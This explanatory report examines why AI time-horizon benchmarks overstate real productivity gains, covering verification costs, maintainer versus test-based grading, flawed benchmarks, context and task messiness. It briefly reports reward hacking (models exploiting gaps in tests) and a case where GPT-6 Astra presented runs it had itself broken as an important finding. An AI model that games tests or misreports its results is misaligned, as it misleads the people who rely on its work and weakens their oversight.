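| Redoing rejected work | 9 (15% of 60) | 9 (15% of 60) | 3 (5% of 60) |
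| Total | 34 | 28 | 10.2 |
| Speedup factor | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.9 |

A fivefold speedup on this task means finishing it in 12 minutes. If prompting and waiting take 13 minutes, that is impossible even if the code is perfect and nobody checks it. Kwa expects speedups above five for whole projects only if AI writes better code than people do, if the work is quick to verify and reward hacking is rare, or if prompting and waiting both become much faster than they were in his own work.

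Differences in how long it takes to check the AI's work help explain why the benchmark and the trial gave such different impressions. AI can save the most time when its work is quick to verify, as it is on the benchmark's tasks, but most developers in the trial read every line of the AI's code.

Newer models still show a gap between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

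Many organizations now use AI to check AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. About 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. AI review saves these organizations time only if it catches the errors. Otherwise, they are trusting the output and will spend time fixing the bugs later.

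Lijo tested how the error rate given to an AI reviewer affects its checking. The reviewer examined short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up, and 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, no errors got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. The experiment used a single model and planted errors, so it shows only that an AI reviewer can check too little.

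### Why people use AI when it slows them down

In METR's trial, developers could always ignore the AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Having more options can't leave a worker who chooses correctly worse off by their own standards. So if AI makes people slower on average, they must either be misjudging when it helps or care about something other than speed.

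People can easily misjudge whether an assistant saves them time, because they remember its successes better than its failures. *The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025) compares AI to a slot machine. Losing ten minutes on a useless answer is an ordinary annoyance, but a ten-minute prompt that replaces four hours of work feels like magic. The user may not notice having already spent six hours on failed prompts. Glyph expects people to underestimate the time they spend checking the AI's answers and overestimate how often it succeeds.

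In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with AI takes about 11 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If the person keeps retrying until the AI succeeds, using AI takes about 49% as long as working by hand when half the attempts succeed, 98% when a quarter succeed, and 122% when a fifth succeed. A user who thinks the success rate is one in three when it is really one in five would expect to finish about a quarter faster but would actually take about a fifth longer. Glyph recommends deciding in advance how long to keep trying.

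People may also accept slower work because it is easier, as some of the trial's developers may have done, or because the result is better. Huang and colleagues show that a choice that suits the worker can lower the value of the work to the organization. They also find that a small difference in people's ability to check AI output can move them abruptly from one way of working to another, so two similar developers could use the same tool very differently.

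Better judgement about when to use AI could be worth a lot. If people knew in advance which attempts would fail, they would do those tasks by hand from the start and avoid the wasted prompting, waiting and checking. The average saving per task is

failure rate × (prompting + waiting + checking)

In the 71-minute example, this comes to half of 41 minutes, or 20.5 minutes. The average time falls to 50.5 minutes, and the speedup factor rises from 0.85 to 1.2 with the same model. The gain could be larger, because people who knew an attempt would succeed could skip some of the checking.

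Knowing the type of task helps people decide what to delegate, even if they can't predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Suppose that both types of task take 60 minutes by hand, that each attempt with an agent takes 25 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and that failed tasks are then done by hand. Delegating would reduce the average time to about 38 minutes for monitoring but increase it to 70 minutes for inference code. Someone who delegated only the monitoring would therefore save time on average.

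METR's trial cannot show how much its developers would have gained from better choosing when to use AI, because nobody knows which tasks AI helped on. Lijo calculated that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that a rejected attempt is worthless, but people can often repair one faster than they can start again. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated that 15 AI-written pull requests would need an average of 42 minutes of work each before maintainers could merge them, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. If the person in the 71-minute example could repair each failed attempt in 26 minutes, the total would fall to 54 minutes, a small speedup instead of a slowdown. But the equation can also underestimate the time lost to a failed attempt, because the person may spend a long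 time trying to repair it before starting again.

The timing of checks matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking it at intermediate points. People supervised tasks of 8 to 16 steps, including online shopping and image editing. Intermediate checks reduced the total time by 13.5% on average. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent made an error early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was quicker because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

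Learning can shift the result in either direction. Time spent experimenting with a tool may lead to better prompts and better choices later, so a short study can include that time but end before the benefit appears. In a discussion of METR's trial written up by AI Engineer (2025), an audience member recalled company data from Meta that showed a loss at first and a gain after some months, a plausible but second-hand account. But people who delegate a task may learn less about it. Becker describes a job with two parts, of which the AI can do only the first. If the second part depends on knowing how the first was done, the person must reconstruct that knowledge, and doing both parts by hand may be faster.

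The equation also treats waiting as lost time, but a person who runs several AI agents at once (concurrency) can prompt one agent or check its work while another is running. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) looked at seven METR technical staff. The person with the largest estimated time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. The analysis could not show that concurrency caused the saving, and it treated its estimates as upper limits. Developers in the 2025 trial did one task at a time, so the trial may have missed this benefit. Concurrency removes only the waiting, so the 71-minute example would still take 66 minutes without its 5 minutes of waiting.

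Finally, the equation doesn't give a sensible speedup for tasks that a person could not do alone. The human time would either be infinite, which would make the speedup infinite too, or have to include the time needed to learn a new skill. AI may be most valuable on such tasks, but a speedup factor can't measure that value.

### Why doubling the time horizon need not halve human effort

A longer time horizon directly reduces only one of the four costs, the time spent redoing rejected work. Suppose that a person's rejection rate matches the failure rate from METR's curve, with the slope measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that prompting, waiting and checking stay at 41 minutes. The 60-minute task then changes as follows:

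| Time horizon | Attempts that fail | Total time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 71 minutes | 0.85 |
| 2 hours | 33% | 61 minutes | 0.98 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 53 minutes | 1.1 |
| 8 hours | 11% | 48 minutes | 1.3 |

Making the horizon eight times longer cuts the person's time by only a third, and a longer horizon cannot bring that time below 41 minutes unless the other parts of the work get shorter too. Checking should get quicker as errors become rarer, but in Lijo's model, if finding an error takes 5 minutes, each halving of the error rate saves only about 3.5 minutes. Once an assistant is reliable enough that people can stop checking its work, they no longer spend time on checking, which is the largest of the fixed parts.

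People may also respond to better models by giving them larger tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of decisions, some of which the AI cannot predict and the person must specify. The person also has to check the output and correct errors, and all of this work grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but doubling the task's size still roughly doubles the effort.

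In Liang's simulations, the person had to specify 30% of decisions. A more capable agent that also corrected most of its own mistakes left the person about 92% fewer errors, but human effort fell by only 57% because the person still had to specify just as many decisions. Liang's assumptions make human effort grow in proportion to task size, so the simulations do not test whether real work behaves this way. Automated tests could make checking almost independent of task size, and one high-level instruction could settle many smaller decisions. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents become able to learn what a person wants during a task, since the person would then have less and less to specify as the work went on.

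## Work that passes the tests but cannot be used as it is

The last table used a model's failure rate on METR's benchmark to estimate how often a person would reject its work. That estimate is probably too low, because people also reject code that passes its tests. A maintainer may send back a working change because it lacks documentation, ignores the project's conventions or duplicates an existing function. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the work could be used as it stands, so these faults count. METR has twice compared holistic with algorithmic scoring on AI-written code, and both times the holistic scores were much lower.

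### Eighteen tasks from the trial's own projects

In August 2025, METR tried to reconcile the slowdown in the developer trial with the one-hour time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It took 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, which has 8 million lines of code, and three came from Hypothesis, a Python testing library with 100,000 lines. The tasks had taken human maintainers 20 minutes to four hours, or 1.3 hours on average.

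To give the model a fair chance, the researchers prepared a working copy of the project for each task and read every task description to check that it didn't depend on private knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone in a simple scaffold. The researchers told it to complete the whole task, test the result and run the project's formatting checks. It could not see the scoring tests, which came from the person who made the original change. In several attempts it found that person's finished solution on GitHub, and the researchers excluded those attempts.

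Claude passed all the tests in 38% of the remaining attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. The researchers then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt for each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
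| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems, and the average was 3.8. Apart from faults in the core function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Only four submissions passed, which is too few for a firm comparison, but passing the tests seems to be a poor indicator of whether the rest of the job is done.

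The repair times in the previous section come from these 15 submissions. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. These figures imply an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed.

The repair times are rough guesses and may be too low, because the reviewers could compare each submission with the finished human version, whereas a developer would first have to work out what was wrong. Even if the estimates are accurate, they leave some of the slowdown unexplained. A developer who repaired an average submission in 42 minutes could spend another 36 minutes prompting, waiting and checking before the total exceeded the time the original work took.

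### A function that worked and still needed repair

One stdlib task was to add a function that extracts part of a string of text without splitting a visible character. One visible character may be stored as several units. A family emoji, for example, joins several separate emoji with invisible connectors. JavaScript's built-in slicing function counts the units, so it can split the family emoji. The new function had to count visible characters instead. Given the emoji for a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, it should return the pizza when asked for the text between positions 1 and 2, because the count starts at zero.

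The human author had written 26 tests for this function. They covered empty strings, positions past the end of the text, negative positions that count backwards, and emoji with different skin tones. Claude's function passed them all, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version.

The human version calls an existing stdlib function to count the visible characters, then steps through the string to collect the ones it needs. Claude did not use that function and wrote a new helper that lists every boundary between characters. It also added type checks on each input, which the reviewer considered redundant. Claude's version behaves the same way but gives the maintainers more code to read and look after.

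The submission's core function worked, but its own tests were inadequate, its documentation fell short of the project's standard, and it had formatting errors. In all, it had four of the five kinds of problem. The estimated repair time was 15 minutes, the shortest for any submission that passed the tests.

Code that passed its tests was not always quicker to fix than code that failed. In a Hypothesis task, Claude's code failed two tests because it ignored custom rules that users can register, and the reviewer estimated that it needed 20 minutes of work. Another stdlib submission, a function that runs a piece of code on every item in a list, passed its tests but needed 30 minutes of work. That function also returned the list when it finished, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions did not make clear which was right, and no test covered the difference.

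### Why the 38% matters

The 38% pass rate is evidence against the idea that the slowdown occurred because the trial's tasks were much harder for AI than the benchmark's. METR's benchmark curve predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed on about 43% of tasks that take 1.3 hours, and 38% is well within the margin of error. Judged on core function alone, the trial's tasks were about as hard for AI as benchmark tasks of the same length.

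Claude therefore did about as well on real projects as on the benchmark when a program graded its work, but much worse when a person graded it. This difference in grading accounts for part of the disagreement between the time horizon and the trial. METR now gives this result as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains. The 1.3 hours came from people who knew the projects, while the benchmark's times came mostly from contractors new to the code. A newcomer would probably have needed longer, so the tasks may have been harder than their recorded length suggests. The review was also very small. Even if the true merge rate were 18%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of no successes in 15 attempts.

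The results also depend on the choice of tasks and tools. Both projects are large and have strict standards, and many software teams would accept less documentation or fewer tests. METR selected tasks for which the human author had written tests, and such tasks may be more clearly defined than most. It also used a basic scaffold, and thought that more computation or a prompt with good examples from the project might remove some of the faults.

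### What maintainers would merge

METR's own researchers reviewed the August submissions, and other reviewers might have been more lenient. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which project maintainers did the reviewing. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to fix each issue, and an automatic grader runs tests that came with the original human fix.

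Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests came from five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know which submissions came from AI. They either accepted each one or asked for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

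The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so a model should not lose marks for every rejection. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the difference was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

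Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the project or did not properly fix the issue, and the tests missed these faults. The researchers also tried a more generous standard that counted a change as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The adjusted scores were still only about half the automatic ones, so the result does not depend on maintainers rejecting nearly finished work over small details.

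A time horizon depends heavily on the grader. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic grader and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Neither figure is precise, because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths and the researchers had to extrapolate beyond it. But they consider the large gap between the two figures robust.

The March maintainers accepted some AI-written work and the August reviewers accepted none, but the studies had different standards. The human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average in the March study, compared with more than 500 in the August study. The March maintainers were also told to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. All four August submissions that passed the scoring tests lacked adequate tests of their own, so each would have failed for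 that reason alone.

METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt at each issue and could not revise their work after feedback. Human developers usually revise theirs, and the projects had already merged the human-written changes used for comparison. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the quality problems.

A test score therefore overstates how often a first attempt is ready to use, but the study does not show how much human time it would take to finish the attempts that aren't ready. A rejected change may need a one-line comment and another minute of the agent's time, or an hour of a maintainer's attention. The researchers suggest a future study that compares how long AI agents and people take to reach a finished change, including review and revision. That would be much closer to what a productivity trial measures.

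### Whether the gap is growing

In the March study, the adjusted merge rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. If that difference were real and lasting, forecasts based on test scores would become more misleading over time.

The evidence that merge rates rise more slowly than test scores is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the result was significant only at the 10% level, and the trend came from just five models. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The results also varied by project. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and pytest, by more than 20 points a year, but faster for scikit-learn, by 12 points a year. METR treats the finding as only suggestive.

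Even a precise estimate of this kind would be easy to misread. Suppose maintainers always merge half of the changes that pass the tests. If a newer model raises the test score from 40% to 60%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 30%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, even though a passing change is as likely to be usable as before. The share of passing changes that maintainers merge would tell a forecaster more, because a fall in that share would mean that test scores were becoming a worse guide to usable work.

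### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Programmers usually write tests to check one particular solution, and the tests may require details that the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem in another valid way then fails them.

The March study assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, the researchers showed maintainers 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one issue. Correcting for errors at that rate made little difference to the results. But the sample was small and not random, so overly strict tests could be more common in the benchmark as a whole.

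OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that SWE-bench Verified had fundamental design and contamination problems and no longer gave useful information about coding ability. Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's problems or solutions, which can raise the model's score without making it better at new work. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks.

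OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious faults there too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In a separate assessment, AI agents reviewed tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Experienced software engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

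These faults bias scores in both directions. Models lose marks for correct work when the tests are too strict, or when the task description is misleading or omits something the tests require. They gain marks for incomplete work when the tests cover too little. Inadequate coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Most of the broken tasks therefore probably lower scores.

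Adding or subtracting 30 points would not correct a score. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some broken ones, either because the tests are too lenient or because it happened to meet a hidden requirement. Such faults are common in other benchmarks too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that reviewers at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had recently judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more.

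Overly strict tests do not help explain the slowdown in METR's trial. Removing them would raise the models' benchmark scores, which would make it more surprising that the same models failed to save developers time.

### How training can widen or narrow the gap

The way companies train their models may also raise benchmark scores without making the work equally usable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce work like the attempts that scored well. This method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

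If a model is trained with a reward that depends only on passing tests, a clear, well-documented solution earns no more than a messy one that also passes. The model can therefore get better at passing tests without producing work that needs less repair. It can also get better at exploiting gaps in the tests, known as reward hacking, because this earns the full reward. METR warned in August 2025 that pushing up scores on automatically graded benchmarks could make reward hacking worse without a matching gain in productivity.

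Companies could reduce this problem by rewarding models in training for more of what maintainers want. A program can already detect formatting errors and measure how much of the code a set of tests runs. Documentation and readability are harder to score automatically, but a second AI model could grade them against the project's standards. If its grades are accurate enough, training can reward the qualities that ordinary tests miss, and the difference between algorithmic and holistic scores should shrink.

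Some of these qualities have already improved. In the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models', although its time horizon by the automatic grader was slightly longer than Claude Opus 4's. Two models that pass tests about equally well can therefore leave maintainers with different amounts of work.

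AI judges are less reliable where experts find it hard to say what good work is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. They built 92 pairs from experienced researchers' ratings, using only those the researchers were strongly confident in. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

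With 92 pairs, 60% is about two standard errors better than guessing. A company that used such a judge to train a model to write research proposals would reward the wrong proposal in about four pairs out of ten. Deciding whether a function has adequate documentation is probably much easier. AI judges may therefore narrow the gap for routine software work well before they narrow it for research.

The gap could also shrink if standards change. Documentation and tidy code exist partly to help people, who have limited memories and read slowly. If AI agents do most of the maintenance, some of today's requirements may matter less. METR considers this somewhat unlikely, because good tests and documentation are useful to anyone working on a large project.

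### Hand-graded work in late 2026

The models in METR's two grading studies are now old, but much newer ones still produce work that people would send back. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely automate the task. In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

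Epoch would have rejected the models' work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, leaving the hardest part of the job to a person. They did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

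In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that only confirmed the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this error. Someone who relied on the report could have lost far more time than they saved by having GPT-6 Astra run the experiment.

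Newer models still have this problem. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index that Epoch calculates from benchmark scores.

Epoch's average scores understate progress in one respect. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay below 100% even as AI takes over more of Epoch's work.

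METR has also started to include work that a program cannot easily grade. The November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues covered the evaluation designs that METR's staff did not find useful, as well as a task in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

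Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Human grading is slow, and graders disagree, as the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human-written code shows. Suppose people accept 40% of one model version's work and 50% of the next version's. Researchers would need about 385 independent reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. METR's March study had 296 reviews of AI-written work across all five models.

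## How context and expertise change the length of a task

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Most of the people METR timed for its benchmark were new to the task. The developers in its 2025 trial knew their projects well and could probably do far more in an hour than a newcomer to the same code. Comparing a time horizon with the trial therefore requires converting between the two groups' times.

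The groups differ mainly in context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs, know which file to open, and know whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little context, but developers use it all the time in their own work.

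### The same fixes by maintainers and contractors

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the original time-horizon paper, compares how long maintainers and outside contractors took on the same tasks. The maintainers had fixed issues in one of METR's own code repositories as part of their job. Outside contractors and three AI models attempted four of the same tasks.

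Maintainers graded the results as if they were reviewing pull requests. A fix scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The table includes the average scores of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
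|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a chart-drawing step that stopped with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Change how a resampling procedure weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fix one half of a two-part issue (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 | 0 |

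Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A one-hour horizon on the contractors' scale is therefore about 3 to 12 minutes on the maintainers'. By the same ratio, the trial's average two-hour task would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours.

The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At the time, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, it should have succeeded on about 83% of these four tasks based on the maintainers' times, or about 31% based on the contractors'. Its average score was 0.43. Four tasks are too few to test the fit properly, especially since the model did well on two and scored zero on the others.

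The contractors often did not know the project's tools or statistical methods. The models knew these but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. None of the three models managed to add the simple comments in about 30 attempts. The time a newcomer takes may therefore predict how often an AI fails, even when the two struggle with different things.

### Why experts have less to gain

Context also affects how much time AI can save, even if its success rate stays the same. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade an AI's attempt and contractors took 8, so maintainers were about twice as fast at checking the work. But they were 5 to 18 times as fast at doing it.

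Suppose that prompting and waiting take 5 minutes for the chart-drawing fix, and that the AI succeeds half the time for both people. The contractor spends 13 minutes on each attempt and avoids an average of about 40 minutes of work, for a net saving of about 27 minutes. The maintainer spends 8.5 minutes on each attempt but avoids an average of only 2.5 minutes of work, for a net loss of 6 minutes.

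The example exaggerates the maintainer's loss, because easy issues took less time to grade than the average and few people would delegate a five-minute fix. It still helps explain why AI slowed down the trial's developers more on tasks they knew well. The contractor's saving is also less certain than it looks, because contractors judged the work less consistently. Different contractors' scores had a correlation of only 50 to 60%, compared with 88 to 91% between maintainers.

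### Why the conversion is only rough

The range of 5 to 18 comes from four tasks in one repository, and in one of them the contractor's fix was not ready to merge. Finishing it would have taken longer, so the ratio for that task is too low.

The conversion also assumes that newcomers take the same multiple of the maintainer's time on long tasks as on short ones. But in the table, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed 80 minutes or so spent learning the project. If so, a newcomer would need about 3 hours 20 minutes for a maintainer's two-hour task, instead of the 10 to 36 hours the conversion gives.

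Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes. The geometric mean of those times is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR used to represent that category. On two fixes estimated at one to four hours, the contractors averaged 2 hours 12 minutes, only 10% more than METR's representative figure of two hours.

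Time estimates can distort the apparent rate of progress if they are too low by a larger factor for short tasks than for long ones. On SWE-bench Verified, where the estimates assume some familiarity with the code, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators' low estimates for easy tasks caused part of this difference by making the weaker models' horizons too short.

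Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% pass rate (give or take 19 points) in METR's August 2025 test on the trial's projects is another reason to doubt the larger multiples. For tasks that take a maintainer 1.3 hours, the average in that test, the model's benchmark curve gives these predictions:

| Assumption about the newcomer's time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| Same as the maintainer's | 43% |
| 80 minutes longer | 27% |
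| 5 times as long | 13% |
| 18 times as long | 4% |

The first two predictions are within the margin of error, but the last two are not. Context may have mattered less than usual in this test, because METR had checked that the tasks didn't depend on private knowledge. Still, the test suggests that the 3-to-12-minute conversion is too severe for tasks of an hour or more.

People graded the models' work in METR's repository, so some of the low scores in the contractor comparison may reflect poor quality as well as missing context. Multiplying the 5-to-18-fold difference by the gap between test scores and merge rates would count some failures twice.

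Skill also complicates the conversion. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so the tasks would take most people longer than the benchmark indicates. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors. METR paid the contractors to spend up to eight hours on a task, but when it applied its time-horizon method to them, their horizon was only about 1.5 hours. METR considers this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to another task.

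The context gap may also shrink. New employees lack context too, and Kwa and colleagues note that they often need weeks before they contribute much. This is one reason the paper tries to forecast when AI will reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours). A model that could do a month's work might be able to learn a project much as a new employee does.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR's benchmark differs from ordinary work in other ways besides missing context. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while in ordinary work, finding out what someone wants can be a large part of the job. Automatic scoring also limits how open-ended the benchmark's tasks can be and how much judgement they require.

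The benchmark also involves no other people. Writing for METR in January 2026, Kwa pointed out that most projects lasting months require collaboration, and that METR had no tasks in which a model exchanges messages with a person. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with none.

Few of the benchmark tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and most can still be completed after a single mistake. The environment also rarely changes unless the model changes it. A developer at work, however, may find that a colleague has edited the same file, or may make an error that can't be undone.

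METR mostly writes tasks that current models cannot do but might manage within one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and AI, but Kwa acknowledges that choosing tasks this way could still introduce bias. Benchmarks for AI research have a similar weakness. METR (2026) considers it plausible that agents can solve "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use.

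It is hard to predict which differences will hurt AI. In one experiment, METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents and replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. Measured by typical human time, the task became more than twice as long, going from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed. The new instructions didn't name the report, so o1 searched more widely.

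### Progress on messier tasks

To study these differences together, Kwa and colleagues gave the longer benchmark tasks a messiness score. They listed 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder for AI, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, the possibility of irreversible mistakes, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks, and each task got one point for every property it had.

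The benchmark tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messiest benchmark tasks were fairly tidy by comparison.

Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, so if a task's length implies a 50% success rate, three extra points would reduce that to about 26%. This rough straight-line estimate can't extend to very messy work, because seven extra points would bring the predicted success rate in this example below zero.

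The researchers chose messiness properties that seemed to cause trouble for the models of the time, which probably overstates the effect of messiness. The score may also be worse at predicting how later models perform.

Models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, with no sign that progress had stalled on the messier ones. Messiness can therefore help explain why AI is less useful at work than a benchmark suggests, even if its usefulness is still growing. But the benchmark has no tasks as messy as writing a research paper, so the results don't show whether progress on such work has been equally fast.

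### Horizons outside software

Time horizons differ much more between kinds of work than between tidy and messy software tasks. In 2025, METR found that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. At that ratio, a model with a one-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds for visual computer use. Kwa gives poor visual perception as one reason. He also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. These figures describe models from 2025 and are a poor guide to the size of the gap in late 2026.

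For some kinds of work, a time horizon may not be meaningful, because the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2025 analysis in which Kwa and Vincent Cheng found this for video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues, who found in 2026 that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa also points to SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why.

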